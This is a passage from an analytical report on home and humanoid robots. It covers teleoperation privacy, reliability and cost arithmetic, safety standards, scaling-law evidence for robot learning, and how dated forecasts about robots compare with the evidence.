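The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and give the expert access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it.

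1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply the data the company needs to improve it. 1X says sharing is optional. But an owner who refuses the remote experts would have a robot that does only basic chores, where its help is worth least.

### Chinese pilots and cleaning by the session

The Chinese start-up GigaAI planned to put 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots in employees' homes at the end of May 2026, according to Fast Company. The S1 has two arms and wheels, and GigaAI's demonstrations show it chopping vegetables, frying eggs, loading a washing machine and making a bed. The company plans to run free trials in Wuhan in the first half of 2027 and to start selling the robot in shops in June 2027 for about $15,000.

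A trial in employees' homes is a sensible start because the testers know how to stop the robot and have reason to be patient with it. For the same reasons, it is weaker evidence than a trial with ordinary families. Another Chinese company, OneRobotics, is sending robots into homes, care facilities and shops mainly to record data on tasks such as tidying kitchens and bathrooms.

Two companies in San Francisco sell cleaning services rather than the robots themselves. Gatsby charges $150 a session, whatever the size of the flat. Its humanoid wipes surfaces and cleans floors, and a person takes over remotely for harder jobs. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour and brings a humanoid to the customer's home, according to Hindustan Times. Neither price shows how much of the work the robot does alone, because customers are paying for a clean flat and the company can use as much human labour as it needs.

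### What 99% means for a household with 20 chores a day

A busy household might do 20 small chores a day, such as clearing a table, emptying the dishwasher or putting away a basket of clothes. If a robot completes each chore with probability p, and failures are independent, its chance of completing them all is p²⁰ for a day and p¹⁴⁰ for a week.

| Success rate per chore | Failures per year | Days without a failure | Weeks without a failure |
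|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 730 | 12% | Almost none |
| 99% | 73 | 82% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 7 | 98% | 87% |

A robot that does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 99% of them fails about once every five days. In terms of time alone, it is still worthwhile. If each chore takes a person six minutes, the robot saves about 730 hours a year, and at ten minutes per failure the owner loses only about 12. Even at 90%, the robot would save far more time than its failures took up.

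The most troubling failures are the few that do lasting damage. If one failure in 50 breaks something, soaks a carpet or leaves a cooker on, a robot that succeeds at 99% of tasks would cause about three such accidents every two years, and one that succeeds at 90% would cause more than one a month. No company has published the share of a home robot's failures that are serious.

A 99% laboratory result may also be less certain than it looks. Generalist reported that GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on six tasks, including folding T-shirts 86 times in a row and packing blocks more than 1,800 times. By the rule of three, 86 attempts without a failure show only that the success rate is at least about 96.5%, with 95% confidence. The company acknowledged that some tasks would need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

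### Wear, batteries and price

Demonstrations last minutes, so they don't show which parts fail when a working robot repeats its movements for years. At BMW, the part of Figure 02 that failed most often was the forearm, where the designers had packed three joints, electronics and moving cables. Figure removed the circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist in the next model. The company describes the failures as minimal but doesn't say how many there were.

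Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. An arm that bent a wire once every two seconds, ten hours a day, would reach 20 million bends in about three years. Dust in a factory or grease in a kitchen could shorten the life of other parts.

One argument for starting in homes is that robots would wear out more slowly there. Hindustan Times expects early robots to do low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the house. A household robot working two hours a day would need about 20 months to reach the 1,250 hours that Figure 02 worked at BMW. Mark Rolston, who designed the Apollo humanoid for the robot company Apptronik, instead expects robots to start in factories and then move to shops. He told Fast Company that a humanoid in a home in 2026 "won't get anything done". Both arguments seem right, because homes are gentler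 on the machine but much harder for its software to handle.

Limited battery life adds to the cost of continuous work. Figure 03 runs for four to five hours on a charge, so BMW plans to have a second robot take over while the first charges. The best four-legged robots last about two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground.

The average cost of a Unitree humanoid robot fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says that a machine like the one he bought for about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. Lower prices haven't yet brought robots much ordinary work. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and companies collecting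 training data.

Besides the robot's purchase price, the cost of a finished chore includes maintenance, supervision and the time spent correcting failures, according to Market Business News. Most companies publish no figures for these additional costs.

### Stopping safely on two legs

The usual emergency measure for a fixed industrial arm is to cut the power. A robot on wheels can also stop where it is. GigaAI relies on this for the S1, whose sensors should stop it as soon as it touches a child or a pet. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, and even stopping mid-step could topple it onto whoever it was trying to avoid.

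A robot strong enough for heavy labour can injure people near it. A light, soft robot such as NEO, which weighs 30 kg, can't do heavy labour, and it can still hurt a toddler or break somebody's foot.

Standards offer limited guidance. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014, before companies sold humanoids for household chores. In 2025, a working group began drafting ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. An industrial standard can be written for sites with trained staff, marked zones and a safety officer, which homes lack.

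For now, companies mostly protect people by keeping them away from the robots. Vulcan works in its own zone, and Figure 02 worked behind barriers. Jonathan Hurst, chief robot officer at Agility Robotics, argues that companies should perfect safety in strictly regulated workplaces before they bring humanoids into homes. Agility sells warehouse robots, so this advice suits its business. But companies probably could not measure a very low injury rate in homes without first running robots for many thousands of hours somewhere safer.

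### Remote help as a business

A company can sell a robot that isn't ready to work on its own if people help it remotely. Some delivery companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles. Waymo does something similar on a larger scale, and its vehicles in California stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. The method can pay for itself, and each intervention also produces a recording of a hard case for training.

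The business depends on how many robots one person can look after. Suppose an operator covers ten robots and each independently needs help 5% of the time. Two or more would need help at the same moment about 9% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. Waiting is harmless if the robot is holding a towel, but a robot should not pick up a pan of hot oil unless it has its own operator.

NEO's experts steer the robot through whole chores, so each can serve only one home at a time. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need about 250 full-time operators. At $25 an hour, the labour would cost about $108 per owner each month, more than a fifth of the subscription. Owners who bought the robot outright for $20,000 would pay no monthly fee to cover that labour, unless 1X charged for sessions.

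As the software improves, a home robot company should need fewer operators, and its cost per home should fall. The minutes of human help per hour of robot work may therefore be the most useful figure it could publish. None of the companies described here that were selling or testing home robots had published this figure for paying customers.

### When a slow robot still pays

Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain argue that their slowness is not the main obstacle to using them. A robot can work 20 hours a day, so one that took 2.5 times as long as a person would still do as much in a day as one worker on an eight-hour shift.

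Whether a robot saves money also depends on its price. Figure's humanoid, listed at $130,000 in the survey, sorted packages at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker. Running 20 hours a day, it would do five hours' worth of human work. Over 250 days a year for five years, the purchase price would come to about $21 per hour of human work replaced, or $42 if the company had to buy a second robot to cover charging. For a $50,000 humanoid of the same speed, these figures would be $8 and $16. Maintenance and supervision would add to the cost.

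By this calculation, falling prices could make slow robots worthwhile in factories even if they never got faster. But the robots already in production service don't depend on this argument, because Vulcan works at nearly human speed and Stretch seems to be faster than people. Underwater robots show that a slow machine can save money when the alternative is expensive. The maker of Hydrus, a $45,000 robot that inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, reports savings of as much as 75% on some jobs.

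Rivière and Denain compare a $20,000 home robot, which works while its owner does something else, with a professional cleaner, who charges an average of $175 a visit in the United States. A household that replaced a weekly visit would recover the robot's price in a little over two years, or almost three if it still needed the cleaner once a month for the bathroom and the oven. Both estimates assume a robot that can clean a home, which was well out of reach in February 2026 according to the survey's own ratings.

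Slowness also becomes a problem when chores add up. Twenty chores of six minutes each take a person two hours. A robot working at a fifth of that speed would need ten hours, plus charging, and one working at a tenth would need 20. It would have to vacuum while the family slept or cook while everyone was out. A slow robot saves time only if nobody has to watch it, so the households that could best tolerate its speed would also need the higher success rate required for unsupervised work.

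## Forecasts for the next ten years and the evidence behind them

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, told The Economist that a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself within two years, in an article that Hindustan Times republished in 2026. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. Both forecasts could be right, because a robot with clumsy hands might still assemble other robots in a workshop that engineers had arranged for the job. Neither forecast includes a date for a robot that does chores in a stranger's home.

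The main evidence that mobile robots could handle unfamiliar situations by 2036 is that robot models improve predictably as developers train them on more recordings of people at work. But most published results measure how well a model predicts a movement, and few measure how often a robot finishes a chore in a new place.

### What the scaling laws measure

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Developers of language models use such formulas to estimate how good a larger model will be before they pay to train it. Robot developers usually measure the error on recordings that they did not use for training. The model predicts the next movement from the camera images at one moment, and the error is the difference between that prediction and what the person in the recording did.

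In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented such a law for handling objects. The company had collected 270,000 hours of recordings in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It trained copies of its model on different portions of the collection, then gave each copy the same extra training on 16 sets of tasks. The final error L followed a *power law*:

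L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of data in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants that the company fitted to its results. A small α means slow progress. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would lower the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) fits a different formula to models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view:

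L(D) = a − b·log(D)

In this formula, each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount. It matches NVIDIA's five measurements almost perfectly, but it can't hold forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero. A power law flattens out instead. The two curves can look nearly alike over a twentyfold range, so a good fit there doesn't show how far a thousand times as much data would lower the error.

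Figure says it is the first to measure a scaling law for transfer from people to a humanoid robot. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, its collection of human video, and kept the model size and later training the same. The largest portion was eight times the smallest, according to 腾讯科技. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure forecast the error of the model trained on the most data before training it, and was off by 0.54% of the total improvement across the range. If the portions were one, two, four and eight times the smallest, the forecast covered only one doubling, while ten more doublings would multiply the data by about 1,000.

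| | Training data | Amounts compared | What the error measures | Success of real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-0 | People handling objects | Portions of its collection | Next movement, after extra training on the tasks | Rose with more data, on tasks the robots had trained for |
| NVIDIA, EgoScale | Video from the wearer's viewpoint | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | People's movements | Average progress rose on five trained tasks |
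| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | People using hand-held grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | The gripper's movements | Rose from 53% to 75% in unseen places, on four trained chores |
| Figure, Index | Video of people's daily activities | An eightfold range | The robot's next movement | 56% in unseen homes with Index, 9% without |

### From smaller errors to finished chores

Robots usually perform better when their models have a smaller prediction error. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between this error and its robots' performance on five difficult tasks for jointed hands, such as rolling up a shirt. Generalist compared its models in blind tests on real robots, and success rates rose with the amount of data used in the first stage of training. But the same error matters more in some tasks than in others, since being off by half a centimetre is harmless when handling a towel but prevents a key from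 entering a lock.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has the most useful numbers for Version 2 because it reports success rates in unseen places for several amounts of training data. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the prediction error fell and then rose during training, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its examples, but with 10,000 and 20,000 hours it kept falling. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the success rate from 69% to 75%, which cut failures by about 19%.

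If every further doubling of data cut failures in the same proportion, the robot would need roughly 400,000 hours of data to reach 90% and more than 600 million to reach 99%, over 1,500 times as much. This extrapolation is crude, because a few trials either way would change the result and developers have other ways to reduce failures, such as training on the robot's own mistakes, as Sunday did with laundry. But it shows how a robot could pass the mark for supervised work long before the one for unsupervised work.

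Better methods can speed up progress. Generalist released GEN-1 five months after GEN-0 and trained it on half a million hours of data, less than twice as much as GEN-0. On three tasks with published comparisons, the average success rate rose from 64% to 99%. A model that skipped the first stage of training averaged 19%. Generalist also credits more computing power, better algorithms and practice by trial and error, so the extra data's share of the gain is unknown. The robots had about an hour of practice data for each task, so these results also don't show how well the model works on new tasks or in new places.

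### Fifty thousand hours a day

Figure now collects data much faster than Generalist did. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or working, and says that people in 108 countries had downloaded it. By September 2026, about 35 minutes of new video arrived every second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the inflow was

35 × 86,400 / 60 = 50,400 hours a day

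At that rate, Index would take in more than GEN-0's whole collection every six days. The claim is plausible, since Леви reports that more than 86,000 people contributed each week, and each would have had to film for about four hours a week.

At its September rate, Index would need about 48 years to reach the 100,000 years of material that Goldberg estimated for a large vision-language model. At launch, it was taking in 30 minutes of material a second. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times that rate, which would shorten the time to about seven months. So far, growth has been much slower. Between the launch and September, the number of weekly contributors roughly doubled, but the inflow rose by only a sixth.

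An hour of this video is less useful for training a robot than an hour of robot recordings, partly because the camera doesn't record how hard the fingers press. Figure's software also discards some of the uploads as it checks their quality, looks for fraud, removes near-duplicates and rebalances the mixture of tasks. Figure has said how much people upload but not how much is left after these steps.

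People's hands also look and move differently from a robot's. Physical Intelligence found that, without earlier training on robots, one of its models had separate internal representations for human and robot recordings. The representations overlapped only as the company added more varied robot data from other tasks, and the model then made better use of the human recordings. NVIDIA similarly recommends adding a small amount of data in which people and robots do matching activities. Human video may therefore reduce the need for robot data without removing it.

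Video may be nearly enough to train a robot to walk around a home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot whose navigation training used only video of people could follow commands such as "go to the fridge" in cluttered rooms. The post gives no success rate, but the result is plausible because video shows the route a person takes around a sofa.

The variety of training data matters as well as the number of hours. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. Figure says that every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. 腾讯科技 reports that no test chore made up more than 1.90% of the recordings Figure used to train Helix 2.5. Even so, 1.90% of one day's new recordings would be about 960 hours, more than twice the robot recordings of household chores used to train π0.5. The homes in Figure's test were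 new to the robot, but its training data probably included many examples of folding towels.

Computing power may soon limit progress more than data does. Xiaomi's team had more than 100,000 hours of recordings, but its computing budget limited model comparisons to 20,000. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for its Helix models, according to 智东西. Generalist found that models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. In Xiaomi's tests, going from five to ten billion parameters added only four points to the success rate. Larger models also have to run quickly enough to control a robot.

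The experts consulted by GESDA expect real-world data to remain a major bottleneck for the next five years and the shortage to end only in about 25 years. Generalist, which sells access to models trained on its own data, wrote in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data. The two disagree partly because they differ on whose data and what kind they consider. GESDA considers the whole field, including universities that can't see the companies' recordings, and counts interaction data from real robots.

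### Planning without new training

Gajewski bases his forecast on another argument. He says language models can already plan, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of skilled movements, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. Some evidence supports this. Physical Intelligence's robot did much better at long new tasks when a person told it the steps, so a good plan can overcome part of the difficulty.

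However, the argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". If assembling a robot takes 500 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 61% of the time, unless the robot can notice and repair its mistakes. The parts and the workshop would also be familiar, so a robot could fulfil Gajewski's forecast without being able to load a stranger's dishwasher. Gajewski also has an interest in the outcome, since his company builds robots.

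Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, predicted that such machines would bring "amazing abundance". As The Economist reports it, the prediction has no date, so nobody can check it.

### Hands, touch and safety

In March 2025, Brooks made two forecasts for the ten years to January 2036, which he repeats in his annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers develop new mechanical systems. Brooks has a commercial interest because his company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

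The Economist's article seems to contradict the first part, since it says the top robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. But it also quotes Ludovic Righetti of New York University, who says robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice small differences in temperature. A robot hand might therefore move as well as a human one and still be much worse at finding a slippery plate in soapy water.

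GESDA's experts expect major breakthroughs in robot hardware to take another 15 years, until about 2041. GESDA also expects better hands and touch sensors to make robots commonplace in retail, logistics, recycling and manufacturing within five years. Both forecasts can be right only if robots can become common in these industries without the major breakthroughs.

Many household chores may not require touch sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter and turned a key with cameras alone, and Memo folds laundry without a human-like sense of touch. The lack of touch is a strong objection to a robot that must do every chore, but it matters less for one that folds towels. Brooks's warning about safety applies to machines that walk, so a wheeled robot could pass Version 2 or even Version 3 without contradicting it.

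New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes him as calling some of the excitement about humanoids "downright delusional," though he is optimistic about other robots. He objects to the belief that a human shape will by itself make a robot useful.

### Rare events and reliability

A system can work well for years and then encounter a situation its designers did not prepare for. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, which is a sensible procedure for one broken light. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

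Suppose a home robot can encounter 500 kinds of rare event, each occurring once in 50,000 chores. About one chore in 100 would then include a rare event. A robot that failed at all of these chores but no others would only just reach a 99% success rate. Yet a developer would have to run about 50,000 chores to see any particular kind of event once.

A large fleet is the best answer to this objection. If 10,000 robots each did three chores a day, each kind of event would occur roughly every two days. A Californian robotics executive quoted in The Economist's article estimates that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates videos. But a company first has to place 10,000 robots with people who will put up with their failures, or pay staff to help the robots remotely. 1X has taken more than 10,000 orders for NEO, so it may be among the first to find out whether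 this works in homes.

As The Economist's article points out, doing a task reliably hundreds of times a day for years is also much harder than doing it once, particularly in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. GEN-1 and Memo show that developers can quickly raise a robot's reliability at a single job if they concentrate on it. Neither result shows how quickly they could do the same for 100 chores, or whether the hundredth would take less work than the first.

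### How earlier forecasts turned out

Driverless cars are the closest precedent, and many people expected them too soon. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that when he first published dated predictions in January 2018, much of the press and public believed that truck-driving jobs would soon disappear and roads would soon be safe. His own forecasts mostly give a date "no earlier than" (NET) which he expects something to happen. He reviewed them again in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

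| Forecast | Who and when | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, April 2019 | Brooks wrote in summer 2026 that Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or following in another car |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Brooks, 2018 | Waymo served five in 2025 and more than ten in 2026, with remote help |
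| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | Waymo served the public in 14 cities by early September |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into the house: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, service no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | No plausible demonstration by summer 2026, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | No dependable demonstration of even one of these tasks, according to Brooks |
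| A robot that can get round almost any US home: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | Brooks, 2018 | None by summer 2026, according to Brooks; Figure's test in 30 homes followed in September |

Brooks's record is good, but it looks better than it should because many of his forecasts give only an earliest date. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes too soon, so his forecast about parcels would still be right if no robot delivered one before 2060. Some of his forecasts also give a latest date. He expected a city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks this forecast is in grave danger of being wrong. He says he has been slightly too optimistic overall.

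He also decides for himself whether an event has happened, and without a written test, a forecaster can be strict or generous after the event. He argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what people originally meant by a self-driving car, because staff can instruct the cars remotely and gig workers receive about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. For the forecast of 50 cities, however, he relaxed his definition and accepted services with remote help.

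Companies can benefit from the same vagueness. The term "self-driving car" originally meant a car that needed no driver, on board or remote, and many people expected families to own them. It now usually means a taxi service. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to drift similarly. By 2036, a company might therefore announce that household robots have arrived when its products are wheeled machines that have remote staff and do ten chores in homes the company has scanned.

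The history of driverless cars also shows that the leading company can disappear. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. GM suspended the service and closed the business in December 2024. A home robot that seriously injured a child could do similar damage to its maker, even if it did its household tasks well.

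Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In summer 2026, Brooks wrote that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Soon afterwards, Figure published results from 30 rented homes. Those homes were probably tidier than most, and the chores involved no stairs, so the test doesn't meet Brooks's requirement of "just about any US home". But it weakens his argument, and anyone who relied on his summer review would have underestimated what humanoids could do by the autumn.

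### Matching the forecasts to the claim

The table lists the dated forecasts and the interests of the people who made them. GESDA's five- and ten-year horizons, counted from 2026, end in 2031 and 2036.

| Event forecast | Who forecasts it | Date | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assembles copies of itself | Gajewski, who co-founded a robotics company | By 2028 | None directly; the workplace and parts could be familiar |
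| NEO reaches US homes, then other countries | 1X, which sells it | 2026, then from 2027 | None; remote experts will help |
| Robots become commonplace in shops, logistics, recycling and factories | GESDA's experts | 2031 | Some for Version 2, outside homes |
| Robots may gain a rudimentary ability to adapt to people's intentions | GESDA's experts | 2036 | Well short of Version 3 |
| A product that can get round almost any US home | Brooks, who has a warehouse-robot company | Expensive in 2030 or later, affordable in 2035 or later | The movement part of Version 1, plus stairs |
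| Robot hands remain far worse than human hands | Brooks | Beyond 2036 | Some chores in Versions 2 and 3 |
| Humanoids become a $38 billion market | Goldman Sachs, a bank | 2035 | None |

The last forecast, a bank's figure of $38 billion, comes from Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, an unsigned blog post on whether Brooks may now be wrong. At the average cost of a Unitree humanoid in 2025, about $23,000, that would buy around 1.7 million robots. For comparison, Market Business News reports that companies installed a little over 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025. Even if the bank is right, the total doesn't show what the robots can do.

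GESDA's forecasts for software are too vague to score. At both five and ten years, it expects robots to perform "increasingly complex tasks" and adapt more rapidly to new environments, which almost any progress would satisfy. An earlier version, *Robotic software*, was much bolder. It described mobile robots "conscious of their own intent" becoming commonplace, followed by self-conscious robots that keep learning throughout their lives. The current version instead describes systems that combine learned models with older engineering. GESDA became more cautious while companies were reporting some of their best results.

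Several of these forecasts are easier to reconcile when each is matched to a version of the claim. Brooks is the best-known sceptic, but his date for an expensive robot that can get round almost any home leaves up to seven years for Version 1 to come true by the end of 2036. He warns that his dates for this robot are in real danger of being too early. Version 2 could also come true even if his forecast about humanoids is right, because many chores need neither human-like hands nor legs. Gajewski's robot could appear on schedule without any of the three versions coming true.

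Forecasters still disagree about Version 3 and about the 99% mark for unsupervised work. Gajewski thinks robots will be able to plan complex tasks as soon as they have reliable hands, while GESDA's experts expect robots to have only a rudimentary grasp of people's intentions by 2036. The scaling results don't yet show whether more human video will keep reducing failures in new homes at the rate the optimistic forecasts require. Figure could test this at modest cost because it already has four models trained on different amounts of Index. It could fine-tune all four on the same chores, run them in the same 30 homes, and publish how many chores each one finished.
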